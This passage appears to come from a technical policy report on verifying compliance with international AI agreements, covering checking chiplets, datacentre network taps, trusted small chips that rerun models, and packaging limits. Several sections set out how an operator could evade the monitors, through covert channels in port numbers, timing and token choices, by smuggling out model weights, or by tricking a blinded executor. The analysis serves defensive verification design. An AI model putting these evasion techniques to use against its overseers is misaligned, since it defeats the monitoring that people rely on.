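The packager must place a checking chiplet along with the other dies, in a space that the accelerator's designer has already reserved and wired through the interposer. Once the resin has set, nobody can add or replace a chiplet without wrecking the module, so a state cannot wire-bond its own chip into place later. If the chiplet goes beneath the memory, it is needed even earlier, because the memory maker builds the stack on top of it before passing the stack to the accelerator's packager.

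The packager, for its part, would want to test every foreign chiplet thoroughly before using it, because a failed joint can ruin a module full of working dies, each worth far more than the chiplet. Monitoring hardware tends to need many connections for its size because it has to watch so many signals. Aghanoury and colleagues divide a chiplet's cost by the chance that all its joints work, which is the chance that one joint works raised to the power of the number of joints. If each joint works 99.999 percent of the time, a chiplet with 40 joints fails about once in 2,500 times, and one with 2,000 joints fails about once in 50.

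Some future packages will not need an interposer. Jon Peddie Research's *Qualcomm pushes compute next to memory* describes a design that stacks memory on a compute die and mounts both on a standard substrate. Qualcomm wants to avoid interposer packaging because it is in short supply. But dense vertical connections still join the layers, so a checking die in that stack would also go to whoever assembles the stack.

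### Handing the chiplet over

Suppose China makes a chip to check American accelerators. If it were a wire-bonded chip on the server board, Chinese engineers would mount, bond, mould and test it themselves, and load its secret key last. If it were a chiplet inside the accelerator's package, they would ship bare dies to the company that packages accelerators for Nvidia, and would next see them sealed inside hardware that the prover owns. An American chiplet for Huawei's accelerators would presumably go to a Chinese packaging line.

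Chips are easier to attack during packaging and testing than later. Radical Notion's *CWE-1297*, a copy of an entry in a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses, explains that chips arrive at outside packaging and test companies with many debug and test modes still open. Someone there might use one of these to read the chiplet's secrets. The state could close the modes before shipping the chiplet, but the packager would then have trouble testing it and might refuse to put it beside expensive memory.

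The packager could also swap the chiplet for another. Cankaya and colleagues, citing Ilhan and colleagues' survey, list such substitution among the attacks that nobody can patch after deployment. TechWorks' *Securing the Silicon Supply Chain* recommends giving every die its own verifiable identity. A die can derive this identity from tiny manufacturing differences that are very hard to copy. The state could record how each die responds to certain challenges, then repeat the challenges once the accelerator is running. This would catch a swapped die, but it wouldn't show that the packager had connected the right die to the real memory traffic, or that the interposer had no second route around it.

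The finished package is also hard to inspect. Xi, Khan and colleagues at the University of Florida report that electron microscopes, X-rays and terahertz imaging are difficult to use on packages containing several different dies.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose, in *Part III* of the flexHEG series, to deal with the problem by overseeing production. Representatives of the main blocs would be present in every facility, and someone other than the manufacturer would test each guarantee processor. Inspectors would also take about one finished device in 1,000 to examine much more closely. If a packager had altered 1,000 devices, sampling at that rate would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it had altered ten, the chance would be about 1 percent. This might deter a state that wants to run a large forbidden training project, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that stealing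 a powerful model may take only one compromised device. The closest examination usually destroys the chip, and if that chip is a chiplet in the accelerator's package, the accelerator would be lost too.

After the handover, the state would still control design and fabrication, the stages where NIST sees most of the risk of Trojans.

With a block on the accelerator die, the state would lose those stages too, because the accelerator's fab would make the block and the accelerator's packager would package it. The relying state could still contribute a design that everyone can read, such as the open-source block that Petrie and colleagues suggest building from OpenTitan or Caliptra, which are both open security designs. It would then have to confirm that the finished silicon matched the design, a problem that Baker and colleagues say still needs research. Petrie and Aarne count the shared masks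 as an advantage, which they are if the verifier trusts the fab, but a verifier who doesn't would have no separately made part to use instead.

### The wait for new accelerators

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge the practical drawbacks of building checks into accelerators. The manufacturer has to give a lot of help, which may involve its trade secrets. The work has to start years ahead for each type of accelerator, and it does not help with accelerators already in use.

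Their estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for the changeover starts when a manufacturer begins working on it, so a start in December 2026 would bring the switch between the summer of 2030 and late 2034. The design-stage figure is a rough guess, since Nvidia doesn't publish its timelines. Ansari cites a similar earlier estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four years for deployment. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. According to Ansari, on-chip metering still had no working prototypes as of April 2026.

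The rest of the estimate, 2.7 to 3.9 years for old accelerators to stop mattering, depends on rapid growth in computing power. It uses figures from the research institute Epoch AI, which found that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. At that rate, and if nobody retired any chips, today's stock would make up about a tenth of the total after 2.7 years and 4 percent after 3.9. If growth slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, today's stock would take about five and a half years to shrink to a tenth of the total. A treaty that limited data centre construction could itself cause such a slowdown and keep the unchecked accelerators important for longer.

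Baker and colleagues see a similar trade-off. They think features built into AI chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error when verifying a claim. But they see severe security problems with these features, including suppliers the verifier doesn't trust, and expect some insecure chips would need replacing. They class flexHEG with network taps, which states could add to existing accelerators, but note that the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Even a device outside the package might need the accelerator industry's help to work at its best. However, they judge that a full version of any one of their six verification layers could verify compliance by itself, and only one of the six is built into the AI chip. If they are right, putting the checking hardware in the accelerator's package could provide better evidence, but an agreement could work without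 it.

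## The case for separate chips that each side makes for itself

Two rival states could also check the same data separately, each with its own chips outside the accelerator, instead of looking for a chip that both trust. Each side would see everything the other side's chips sent out. Cankaya argues for this approach in the June 2026 working paper and wants researchers to give low priority to processors meant to satisfy both sides.

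One reason for each side to make its own chips is that it is hard to show that a chip does nothing beyond its stated function. Researchers have made a hardware Trojan by changing only the chemical doping of a chip's transistors, which leaves the layout unchanged and is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust and, by Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple custom chips.

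The only parts that both sides would have to trust contain no logic. The main one is an optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that the light in one divides between both. An inspector can check it with a microscope. Another is a data diode, which lets light through in only one direction. If a microscope isn't enough, either side can remove a part and take it to a laboratory.

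### One request through the system

Suppose a customer sends a question to an AI model in an American data centre that China is monitoring. The question arrives over an optical fibre, and a splitter copies the light to a Chinese-made network tap. The fibre also carries file transfers, maintenance sessions and other customers' requests, and the tap does not tell them apart. It hashes the data in groups of packets and sends out only the hashes. The tap handles the outgoing answer in the same way.

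The American operator has to be sure that the tap isn't hiding stolen data in its output, so a second splitter gives the operator a copy of every outgoing hash. The operator can calculate the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compare the two sets. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because a malicious tap could hide information in their last few digits. Instead, each side records when the hashes arrive.

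A malicious tap might still signal through the timing or wavelength of its light. To prevent this, the hashes pass through American equipment that converts the light into an electrical signal, then generates new light and sends it out in batches or at random intervals. The Americans could then alter the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy back to the Chinese device, which checks that they haven't changed.

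The operator stores the traffic and writes a manifest of what each run of hashes stands for. Weeks later, the Chinese side picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The operator feeds that data, which never leaves the building, into a sealed room with three small computer clusters, one trusted by the United States, one by China, and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reassembles the packets, and reruns the model to see whether it gives the recorded answer. It then screens the request for forbidden uses. The clusters have to agree before any result leaves the room, and if nothing is wrong, the result may be only the hashes.

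If the operator can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about which model it used, or a machine may be faulty. If the clusters disagree, no result comes out and the two sides investigate. A malicious cluster could disagree on purpose to leak one bit of information, so the sides would have to agree beforehand on how many faults they will tolerate. Cankaya leaves open how the sides would tell a fault from cheating, which could matter a great deal in a crisis.

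As with the chiplet under the memory, random checks would catch widespread cheating, and the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If 0.1 percent of requests break the rules, 3,000 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. But in Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 accelerators handles about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1 percent would be 17 million violations a day. Sampling could therefore help enforce a rule against running an unapproved model as a business, but would do little to enforce a rule that a few dozen requests could break.

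### A small device in charge of a fast one

The clusters in the sealed room have to rerun large AI models, and a state that makes only simple chips can't build a computer fast enough for that. Cankaya proposes giving each side two machines. The "instructor" is a small device with simple logic that the side trusts. The "executor" is a fast AI accelerator that nobody has to trust and could come from the rival.

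The instructor has the customer's question, the declared model, and the operator's recorded answer. It sends the executor the question and the model but withholds the answer, because an executor that had the answer could return it without running the model. The executor runs the model and returns its result, which the instructor compares with the recorded answer. The instructor only has to compare numbers, manage memory and check signatures on software, so it can be small enough for engineers to prove its logic correct. A research system called TrustGuard used a similar small chip to recheck an untrusted processor's arithmetic before releasing any output, and its prototype took only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

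This arrangement greatly helps a state with limited industry. The state can buy the fast chip, which needs advanced packaging, from anyone, and has to make only the slow chip itself.

The operator might get around the blinding by hiding the expected answer in the question and settings it supplies for the rerun, in a form that a doctored executor would recognise. Using executors from several makers would make this harder.

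The rerun also has to match the original exactly. AI accelerators round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The operator would have to record the type of hardware, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work between accelerators, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has reproduced the arithmetic of a small model, Qwen3 4B, in software, but hasn't yet made the method efficient.

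### Fingerprinting everything that leaves the building

In an April 2026 paper published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Cankaya and colleagues describe the tap in more detail. Their "Secure Gateway Device" sits on the links between a cluster and the outside world. It hashes the traffic and also rewrites the parts of each packet where the operator could hide a message.

For example, a computer that opens a connection chooses a port number for it, and usually any free number will do. Choosing 5000 or 5001 could signal a zero or a one. At 1,000 connections a second, a computer could send about 10 megabytes a day this way. The gateway replaces such numbers with random ones and keeps a table so that replies still arrive. If either side chose the random numbers, it could hide messages in them, so each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the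 two. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

Hashes can give away secrets if they cover too little text. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and recover the text by matching the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could guess a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing about 100 packets together.

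The hardware requirements look modest. The paper assumes 100,000 Nvidia accelerators of the H100's generation, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, with about 200 bytes of packet overhead per token. This comes to 40 gigabytes a second. Twelve hashing circuits could keep up using about 13 percent of an FPGA that costs around $4,000. The operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centre. The assumptions are deliberately wasteful, and sending several tokens per packet would greatly reduce the storage needed.

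Nobody has built the gateway yet. The team's Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, which is roughly 8,000 times too slow for the example above. The slowness probably comes more from the simulation than from the design, because other researchers have built packet-rewriting devices that run at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

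A worse problem is that the operator could hide messages in the model's own answers. If the rerun tolerates small rounding differences, the operator can choose between tokens that would both pass, hiding about 0.1 bits in each token. In the worst case, where the operator controls every answer, 200,000 accelerators at full output could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact reruns would prevent most of this leakage, so the whole design depends heavily on them. Faked hardware failures, by comparison, would leak only about a kilobit a day.

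The gateway must also be the only way for data to leave the building. An operator could try to signal through radio waves or the power lines, and Cankaya thinks defenders should aim to keep such channels below a few kilobits a second, since blocking them completely is unrealistic. The design therefore needs guards, cameras and inspections as well as chips. It also assumes that the verifier knows about every data centre. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and its analysis of possible attacks under-developed.

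### An older idea: slow chips that check fast ones

Computer scientists had already asked whether a slow, trusted chip could check a fast, untrusted one. In *Verifiable ASICs*, Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016) considered a government that wants a custom chip (an application-specific integrated circuit, or ASIC) but has only an old fab at home. Their example was India, whose 800-nanometre technology was 25 years behind the leading fabs and about 100 million times worse in chip area multiplied by energy use. The government could order the fast chip from a foreign fab and make a slow chip at home to check each result.

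Their system, Zebra, requires the fast chip to prove its answers. The designers write the calculation as layers of additions and multiplications. The fast chip returns an answer, which is a claim about the last layer. The slow chip then sends random numbers, and the fast chip must return values that turn this into a claim about the layer before. The chips repeat this until the claim concerns only the original inputs, which the slow chip has and can use to check it. If the first claim was false, the later ones will almost certainly be false too, because two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points and the slow chip picks its points at random. For 20 layers of 16,384 operations each, the paper's formula gives a chance of accepting a wrong answer below one in a million billion.

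In earlier systems, producing a proof took at least 100,000 times as much work as the calculation itself, and usually more than 10 million times as much. Zebra needs less, but its overhead is still large under the paper's model. If half the operations in the 20-layer example are multiplications, the slow chip would need about 164,000 multiplications to do the whole calculation itself and about 100,000 to check it, while the fast chip would need about 64 million to produce the proof. This can be worthwhile only because the fast chip uses so little energy per multiplication. Wahby and colleagues estimated that one multiplication takes 220 nanojoules on a 350-nanometre chip and 0.21 nanojoules on a 45-nanometre chip, about a thousand times less.

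Zebra outperformed the slow chip working alone when the technology gap was more than a decade and the calculation had tens of thousands of operations that fitted naturally into layers. The gains were about two- to threefold on large number-theoretic transforms, a calculation common in cryptography, and about twofold on batches of several hundred elliptic-curve multiplications. The slow, trusted chips in these comparisons were made with processes of 180 nanometres or larger. A state with a 28-nanometre fab could make a much better slow chip, so it might gain less from Zebra, or nothing.

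Zebra's slow chip also needed fresh data, computed in advance, for its random challenges. At 10,000 calculations a second, a 10-terabyte drive of this data would last about a day. Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017) called their own earlier assumption of daily hard-drive deliveries "preposterous" in a follow-up paper, *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*. Their new system, Giraffe, included that preparation in its accounting and still broke even once it ran about 30 copies of a calculation in parallel. However, it still needed a large technology gap, and its absolute overhead remained very high.

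Neither system is ready to check AI. Both work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, while AI accelerators mostly use rounded fractions. Newer proof systems can handle language models, but slowly. Cankaya cites one that took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. He keeps such proofs as a backup in case they improve. For now, withholding the answer from the executor takes much less computation, though it gives weaker assurance than a mathematical proof.

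Zebra also needs more than simple packaging. Its two chips exchange so many messages that connecting them through a circuit board would be too slow and use too much energy, so Wahby and colleagues stack them with 3D packaging. They think a government could manage this because stacking needs far less precision than making transistors. But a state that chose Zebra to avoid relying on a foreign fab would still need advanced packaging at home. The instructor and executor in the sealed room exchange only tasks and results, so they can sit in separate boxes.

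### Why training is harder to monitor

The design works best for inference, in which a finished model answers questions. A few hundred accelerators can usually run inference on their own, so the verifier can draw a boundary around them and tap the few fibres that cross it. Training may involve the whole data centre, with groups of accelerators constantly exchanging gradients, the corrections each group computes for the model's weights.

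Cankaya's note on network taps, last updated in April 2026, estimates what it would cost to tap each kind of link.

| Where the tap goes | What it would record | Share of data centre's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | Questions, answers, commands | Under 0.01% |
| Links to storage | Models and training data as they load | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between accelerators | Gradients and other intermediate results | About 0.2–1.5% |
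| Copper links inside a rack | The heaviest traffic between accelerators | No estimate |

Traffic volumes explain much of the difference. A unit of 256 H100s sends less than 1 gigabit a second of text outside, but its links to other units can carry about 200,000 gigabits a second, which is too much to record in full. Cankaya suggests putting a splitter on every link and using an optical switch to pick one at a time at random, so that an FPGA records about 0.01 percent of the traffic. The operator wouldn't know which moments the FPGA would record. But splitters dim the light, and some links have so little light to spare that even a small loss would cause errors.

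Copper is worse, because nobody can split an electrical signal passively at these speeds. The company that makes the switches or signal repeaters would have to add a monitoring port, which Cankaya expects to take at least a year. Relying on that company would reduce the independence from the accelerator industry that made outside taps attractive. Google's largest pods contain more than 9,000 accelerators, and an entire frontier training run could fit inside one without crossing a tap between pods. The verifier could still monitor what enters and leaves the whole cluster, but it would learn much less about what happened inside.

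### What the design asks of packaging

This design puts nothing inside the accelerator's package, so no state has to hand over its dies. Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months and to use parts already on sale.

Those parts aren't simple, however. The FPGA in the cost estimates, a Kintex UltraScale+, is made on a 16-nanometre process and comes in a flip-chip package. An older chip might do, since the hashing speed in the Oxford paper comes from tests on a Virtex-7, a 28-nanometre FPGA, but the Virtex-7 also comes in a flip-chip package.

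The two papers also differ on whether a state can buy its FPGAs abroad. Cankaya and colleagues consider FPGAs safer than ordinary chips because an attacker at the factory can't know which circuit the buyer will load later. They describe a similar approach already used in Germany, where the FPGA in a network card for classified systems receives its circuit in a secure facility after manufacture. The working paper's stricter rule accepts only chips that a state fabricated and assembled itself, which excludes imported FPGAs. A state that followed this rule would need to make its own FPGA or a custom hashing chip, and few states make FPGAs.

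Optical transceivers may be the hardest part to replace. These modules turn light into electrical signals, and high-speed ones contain a sophisticated processor that works out which bits the light represents. If the prover tampered with the transceiver in a verifier's tap, the tap would hash false data without any sign of a fault. Cankaya acknowledges that securing such processors takes years and expensive facilities, even when only one side has to trust them.

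Smaller taps would ease both problems. A data centre with 200,000 accelerators would need nearly 800 taps if each covered a unit of 256, but each tap would have to handle less than a gigabit per second of text, plus whatever else crosses the link. Cankaya thinks a cheap 10-gigabit network card could do that. At those speeds transceivers can be much simpler, and a hashing chip might be slow enough for a state to make on an old process and package with wire bonds.

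## How much data the chip must handle and which package can carry it

The disagreement over packaging is largely about how much data the verification chip must handle. A chip that signs logs exchanges a few megabytes a second with the rest of the server. The memory of a current AI accelerator exchanges over a million times as much with the processor beside it. The links that a network tap or an interlock would monitor carry data at rates between these two.

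A package limits the flow of data because each connection can carry signals only up to a certain speed and only so many connections fit on a die.

### Why a bond wire limits speed

A current creates a magnetic field around its wire, and the field opposes any change in the current. This effect, called inductance, weakens fast signals but hardly affects slow ones. *Demonstration of fine pitch FCOB (Flip Chip on Board) assembly* (2009), from the American physics laboratory Fermilab, puts the inductance of a typical bond wire at about 1 nanohenry per millimetre. A solder bump has about 0.05 nanohenries in total.

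The usual approximation for a straight wire, which appears in *Radio-frequency reflectometry in silicon carbide large-area transistors* (2026), is

L ≈ (μ₀l/2π) × [ln(2l/r) − 1]

where l is the wire's length, r is its radius, and μ₀ is a physical constant. For a wire 2 millimetres long and 25 micrometres thick, this comes to 1.9 nanohenries. Thickness makes little difference because it appears only inside the logarithm, so the main way to reduce the inductance of a single wire is to shorten it.

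The wire's impedance, or opposition to an alternating signal, is 2πfL, where f is the signal's frequency and L is the wire's inductance. At 50 megahertz, slightly faster than the serial link on Infineon's car TPM, a 2-nanohenry wire has an impedance of about 0.6 ohms. That is negligible, since engineers usually design fast signal lines around 50 ohms. A link running at 28 gigabits a second produces a 14-gigahertz wave when it sends alternating ones and zeros, and at that frequency the same wire has an impedance of about 176 ohms. Placed between two 50-ohm lines with nothing to compensate for it, the wire would let through about a quarter of the signal's power and reflect the rest. At the same frequency, a solder bump would have an impedance of about 4 ohms and let through more than 99 percent.

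The uncompensated wire loses half the signal power at about 8 gigahertz. Many newer links reduce the frequency they need by using four signal levels instead of two (PAM4). Each pulse then carries two bits, so a link running at 56 gigabits a second needs the same 14 gigahertz as a two-level link running at 28. But the levels are closer together, which makes the link more sensitive to reflections and noise.

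Power and ground wires have inductance too. If one of the chip's outputs switches 20 milliamps in a tenth of a nanosecond, and the current returns through a single 2-nanohenry ground wire, the chip's ground voltage jumps by 0.4 volts, which is a lot for a chip that runs on about 1 volt. Designers therefore use many parallel wires for power and ground, which leaves fewer contacts for data. Solder bumps also help because they can bring power straight to the middle of the die, as *Millimeter-Wave Propagation within a Computer Chip Package* (2018) points out.

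### How fast wire-bonded links have run

Designers can partly cancel a wire's inductance by adding a small capacitor at each end. *Microwave Package Design for Superconducting Quantum Processors* (2020) describes how the wire and capacitors form a filter that passes signals below a cutoff frequency. For a 2-millimetre wire between 50-ohm lines, a simple filter would raise the share of power transmitted at 4 gigahertz from 80 to about 98 percent. At 8 gigahertz the connection would still lose half the power, so a much faster link needs a shorter wire.

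Two parallel wires have less inductance than one, but their magnetic fields overlap, so the total doesn't fall by half. Spreading the wires in a V shape reduces the overlap. *RF Transceiver for the Multi-Mode Radar Applications* uses a double wire with about 0.8 nanohenries and matches the circuit to it at 24 gigahertz. Radar is easier than data because its circuits can be tuned to a narrow band, while a data link has to pass everything from very low frequencies up to its maximum. Still, the review *Flexible Liquid Crystal Polymer Technologies from Microwave to Terahertz Frequencies* cites low, short wires that worked over a broad band up to 77 gigahertz, and V-shaped wires that worked up to 110 gigahertz.

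Bond wires have carried fast data too. Kam, Yu and colleagues (2006), in *High Speed and Low Noise Packaging Design Methodologies*, sent 40 gigabits a second through a cheap wire-bonded package with a four-layer board as its base. They tested several ways of improving the signal and adopted some of them. These included cutting away parts of the power and ground rings around the die to shorten the critical wires, using a low-loss board material, shielding the signal, and removing some solder balls to shorten its path through the package. The whole channel lost less than half the signal's power at frequencies up to 40 gigahertz. Amkor, a commercial chip packager, made the prototype.

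*High-efficiency compact optical transmitter with a total bit energy of 0.78 pJ/bit* (Kawahara, Tsuchizawa and colleagues, 2025) describes an optical transmitter that reached 64 gigabits a second. Aluminium wires connect its two dies, and the circuit board is hollowed out under one of them to shorten the wires. The test equipment couldn't go any faster, so the wires may not have been the limit. For more than 100 gigabits a second per channel, however, the researchers suggest moving to flip-chip.

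Both teams put great effort into one channel. A verification chip on a 16-lane link would need the same care for 32 signal pairs, 16 in each direction, all close together and interfering with one another. A state's own packaging line would also have to make thousands of copies that all work. These experiments show that bond wires can carry very fast signals, but they are weaker evidence of what a new production line could manage.

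Commercial products are a better guide to that. Xilinx's *Artix-7 FPGAs Data Sheet* (2022) covers a family of 28-nanometre programmable chips that come in both wire-bonded and flip-chip packages. At the faster speed grades, the high-speed lanes run at up to 6.25 gigabits a second in the wire-bonded packages and 6.6 in the flip-chip ones. At the slowest grade, lanes in both packages run at up to 3.75. Wire bonding therefore reduces the maximum lane speed by at most about 5 percent. Only the largest chip in the family is sold exclusively in flip-chip packages.

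Texas Instruments engineers have designed wire-bond packages for somewhat higher speeds. *A novel and accurate methodology for design and characterization of wire-bond package* (Mukherjee and Trombley, 2013) describes how to design standard QFN and ball-grid packages for signals of 5 to 10 gigahertz, for links carrying 10 gigabits a second or more. So a state with ordinary wire bonding and good simulation software could reasonably aim for 10 gigabits a second per lane. It might reach 25 with considerable effort, but it would be unwise for a treaty to depend on that.

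### Edges and faces

A die 5 millimetres square has room for 400 bond wires if the contacts are 50 micrometres apart in a single row around the edge. Even at a wider spacing of 150 micrometres, about 1,100 solder bumps would fit across its face. This difference grows with the size of the die, because doubling its width doubles the number of wires but quadruples the number of bumps.

A TPM needs 32 contacts at most. One stack of HBM3 memory has 1,024 data lines, and one stack of HBM4 has 2,048. To connect 2,048 lines with a single row of bond wires, a die would have to be nearly 26 millimetres on each side, which is about as wide as a fab can print, and the row would still have no room for power, ground or commands. A second row of contacts would help, but the outer wires would be longer because they would have to pass over the inner ones.

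Wire bonding can handle an ordinary memory channel. Synopsys' *Requirements for Implementing High Data Rates using Wire-Bond BGA Packaging* explains how to connect a chip to DDR3, an older type of computer memory, at more than 1,066 megabits a second per line. Chip designers often choose wire bonding for this because it is cheaper. A typical channel has 64 data lines, so at that rate it carries about 8.5 gigabytes a second, roughly a thousandth of the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator.

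An ordinary flip-chip package has enough bumps for HBM but not enough wiring. An HBM stack is about 11 millimetres wide, so 2,048 lines leaving one side need about 186 wires per millimetre. A layered substrate might fit 40 per millimetre in each layer. A single stack would therefore need about five layers of signal wiring, with ground layers between them, and an accelerator has eight stacks. Accelerators use a silicon interposer because its wires are far finer.

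The memory industry is developing a variant of HBM4, called SPHBM4, that uses 512 data lines, each about four times as fast, so that a stack can sit on an ordinary substrate. If it succeeds, some future accelerators may not need an interposer for their memory. But the lines would be too fast for ordinary bond wires, so the change would favour flip-chip packaging.

### From a power sensor to accelerator memory

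Petrie and Aarne's bandwidth figures are for the H100, which is now two generations old. Nvidia lists Blackwell's bandwidth as 1,800 gigabytes a second for NVLink, the direct link between accelerators, and about 8,000 for memory. For Rubin, its 2026 accelerator, it lists 3,600 and about 22,000. PCIe has improved more slowly. Cankaya notes that the first Blackwell models still used fifth-generation PCIe and that only the later Blackwell Ultra officially supports the sixth.

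The table gives total data rates in both directions. The last column is a judgement about what a state could rely on in production, since laboratory results are sometimes faster.

| Connection | Total data rate (gigabytes a second) | Speed of each lane or line (gigabits a second) | Least package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sensor or control bus | About 0.005 | Under 0.05 | Leadframe with wires |
| 10-gigabit network link | 2.5 | 3.1 or 10 | Small board with wires |
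| 100-gigabit link at the data centre's edge | 25 | 25 to 100 | Flip-chip |
| PCIe, 16 lanes | 128 (5th generation), 256 (6th) | 32 or 64 | Flip-chip |
| 800-gigabit data-centre network port | 200 | 100 or 200 | Flip-chip |
| Accelerator to accelerator (NVLink) | 1,800 (Blackwell), 3,600 (Rubin) | About 200 (Blackwell) | Flip-chip |
| Accelerator memory (HBM) | 8,000 (Blackwell), 22,000 (Rubin) | 8 to 11 | Advanced packaging |

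Wire bonding can't handle NVLink or memory traffic, for different reasons. Blackwell's NVLink needs only about 72 lanes, or 144 signal wires, which would fit easily around the edge of a die, but each lane is about 20 times too fast for ordinary wire bonding. The memory lines run at around 8 gigabits a second, which a good bond wire could carry, but there are more than 8,000 of them, too many for wire bonding.

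The gap between the top and bottom of the table is also widening. From the H100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth has grown about sevenfold and NVLink bandwidth fourfold, while PCIe bandwidth has only doubled. Petrie and Aarne warn that a component on the main data path may need upgrading to keep pace with new accelerators, whereas a passive measuring device needs upgrading less often. A treaty that depended on chips near the memory would have to allow for replacing them every few years.

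The 10-gigabit row matters most for a state that has only wire bonding. By Cankaya's estimate, one such link is more than enough for the text leaving a unit of 256 H100s. One long-established version of 10-gigabit Ethernet spreads the data over four lanes of 3.125 gigabits a second, a rate that a wire-bonded Artix-7 can easily handle. But a separate converter would have to combine the lanes for the optical fibre, and the verifier would have to trust that converter too.

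Hashing at this speed is also feasible on an old process. The 256-bit version of SHA-3, a standard hash function, takes in 1,088 bits every 24 steps. A circuit that does one step per clock tick at 250 megahertz can therefore hash about 11 gigabits a second.

Larger links would need either faster packages or more chips. Cankaya and colleagues treat 100 gigabits a second as typical for a link at the data centre's edge. The prover could instead split its outside traffic across many 10-gigabit links, each with its own wire-bonded tap. For a data centre with 200,000 H100s, Cankaya and colleagues estimate about 600 gigabits a second of text in total, which would require at least 60 such links. An agreement that required slower links would let more states make their own taps, but the operator would have to rearrange its network.

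A wire-bonded chip in a PCIe slot could also use a slow connection, because PCIe devices can agree to run at the speeds of older PCIe generations and on fewer lanes. Four second-generation lanes carry about 2 gigabytes a second each way. At that rate, copying all the memory of one Blackwell accelerator would take about a minute and a half. Unless the accelerator paused, the contents would change many times during the copy, so small samples would be more practical.

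### The cost of encrypting each link

An interlock that controls which accelerators work together has to encrypt the data as well as read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computation this takes relative to an H100's capacity. They assume 75 simple operations per byte, about 50 for AES-256 encryption and the rest to check that nobody has altered the message. They multiply the operations per byte by the bandwidth and divide by the H100's 1.98 million billion operations a second.

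This gives their figures of 3 percent of the accelerator's computing power for NVLink, at 900 gigabytes a second, and 11 percent for memory, at 3,000. The printed formula for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory's 3,000 gigabytes a second, which would give 11 percent again. Their stated answer of 0.5 percent matches the 128 gigabytes a second they give for PCIe elsewhere, so the answer is right.

The same method gives similar results for Blackwell. Nvidia rates its B200 at about 4.5 million billion operations a second, so encryption would take about 0.2 percent of that for fifth-generation PCIe, 3 percent for NVLink, and 13 percent for memory. These percentages indicate only rough scale, because AES mostly looks up values in tables and shuffles bits, which an accelerator's multiplication circuits aren't built to do.

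A verification chip would use dedicated circuits instead. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so a circuit that accepts a new block on every clock tick at 500 megahertz, a realistic speed for a mature node, can encrypt 8 gigabytes a second. Encrypting PCIe traffic would take 16 such circuits, Blackwell's NVLink traffic 225, and Blackwell's memory traffic 1,000. If each circuit took 200,000 logic gates, which is a guess, the 225 for NVLink would need 45 million gates. These would take up very roughly 20 square millimetres on a 28-nanometre process, which is less than a die measuring 5 millimetres on each side.

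For the NVLink interlock, encryption would be easier than getting the data on and off the chip. The circuit can avoid most of the encryption delay by computing the encrypting sequence before the data arrives and then combining the two in a single step. Petrie and Aarne note that network cards already encrypt up to 800 gigabits a second. For an interlock that couldn't keep up, they suggest checking the authenticity of randomly chosen parts of the traffic.

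### What sampling does and doesn't save

Sampling seems to allow a simpler package. If the verifier needs only one ten-thousandth of the traffic, a slow chip may be enough.

At that rate, Cankaya's tap for the links between units of accelerators would record about 20 gigabits a second. But data arrives at 400 gigabits a second while the tap is monitoring a link, so the receiver and the first stage of the chip have to run at full speed.

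To average 20 gigabits a second, the tap needs to take in data only about a twentieth of the time. It could store the 500 kilobytes received in a ten-microsecond burst, then spend the next 190 microseconds hashing them. The hashing can then run about 20 times slower and the tap needs much less storage, but the package still has to carry the fast signal.

One solution is to have a fast flip-chip part receive the burst and pass it at a lower rate to a wire-bonded part, which would hash and sign it. The state would still have to trust the fast chip to pass on what it received. Withholding the answer, which stops an untrusted executor from faking results in the sealed room, wouldn't help here because the fast chip has to read the data itself.

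Sampling can reduce the connection speed needed if the accelerator or memory chip selects the data and sends only the sample. A wire-bonded chip could easily check that sample. But the prover's own hardware would then choose the sample, or at least carry out the choice, and the verifier would need some other way to confirm that the selection was honest.

### Old processes and fast links

A faster package helps little if the state's fab can't make transistors fast enough to drive it. The evidence on transistor speed is fairly encouraging for a state with a 28-nanometre process.

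AMD's product page *High Speed Serial* lists the maximum speed per lane for several families of programmable chips. The 28-nanometre families range from 6.6 to 28.05 gigabits a second, and a 16-nanometre family reaches 58. A newer process doesn't always mean faster lanes. AMD's *Features* describes a 7-nanometre chip for 400-gigabit networking whose lanes run at up to 32.75 gigabits a second, only about 17% faster than the fastest 28-nanometre lanes.

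Researchers have reached much higher data rates on old processes. *High-Linearity PAM-4 Silicon Micro-ring Transmitter Architecture with Electronic-Photonic Hybrid DAC* (2024) cites a 200-gigabit transmitter made on a 28-nanometre process and a 112-gigabit one made on a 40-nanometre process. But these are transmitters, and receiving is usually harder because the signal arrives weak and distorted.

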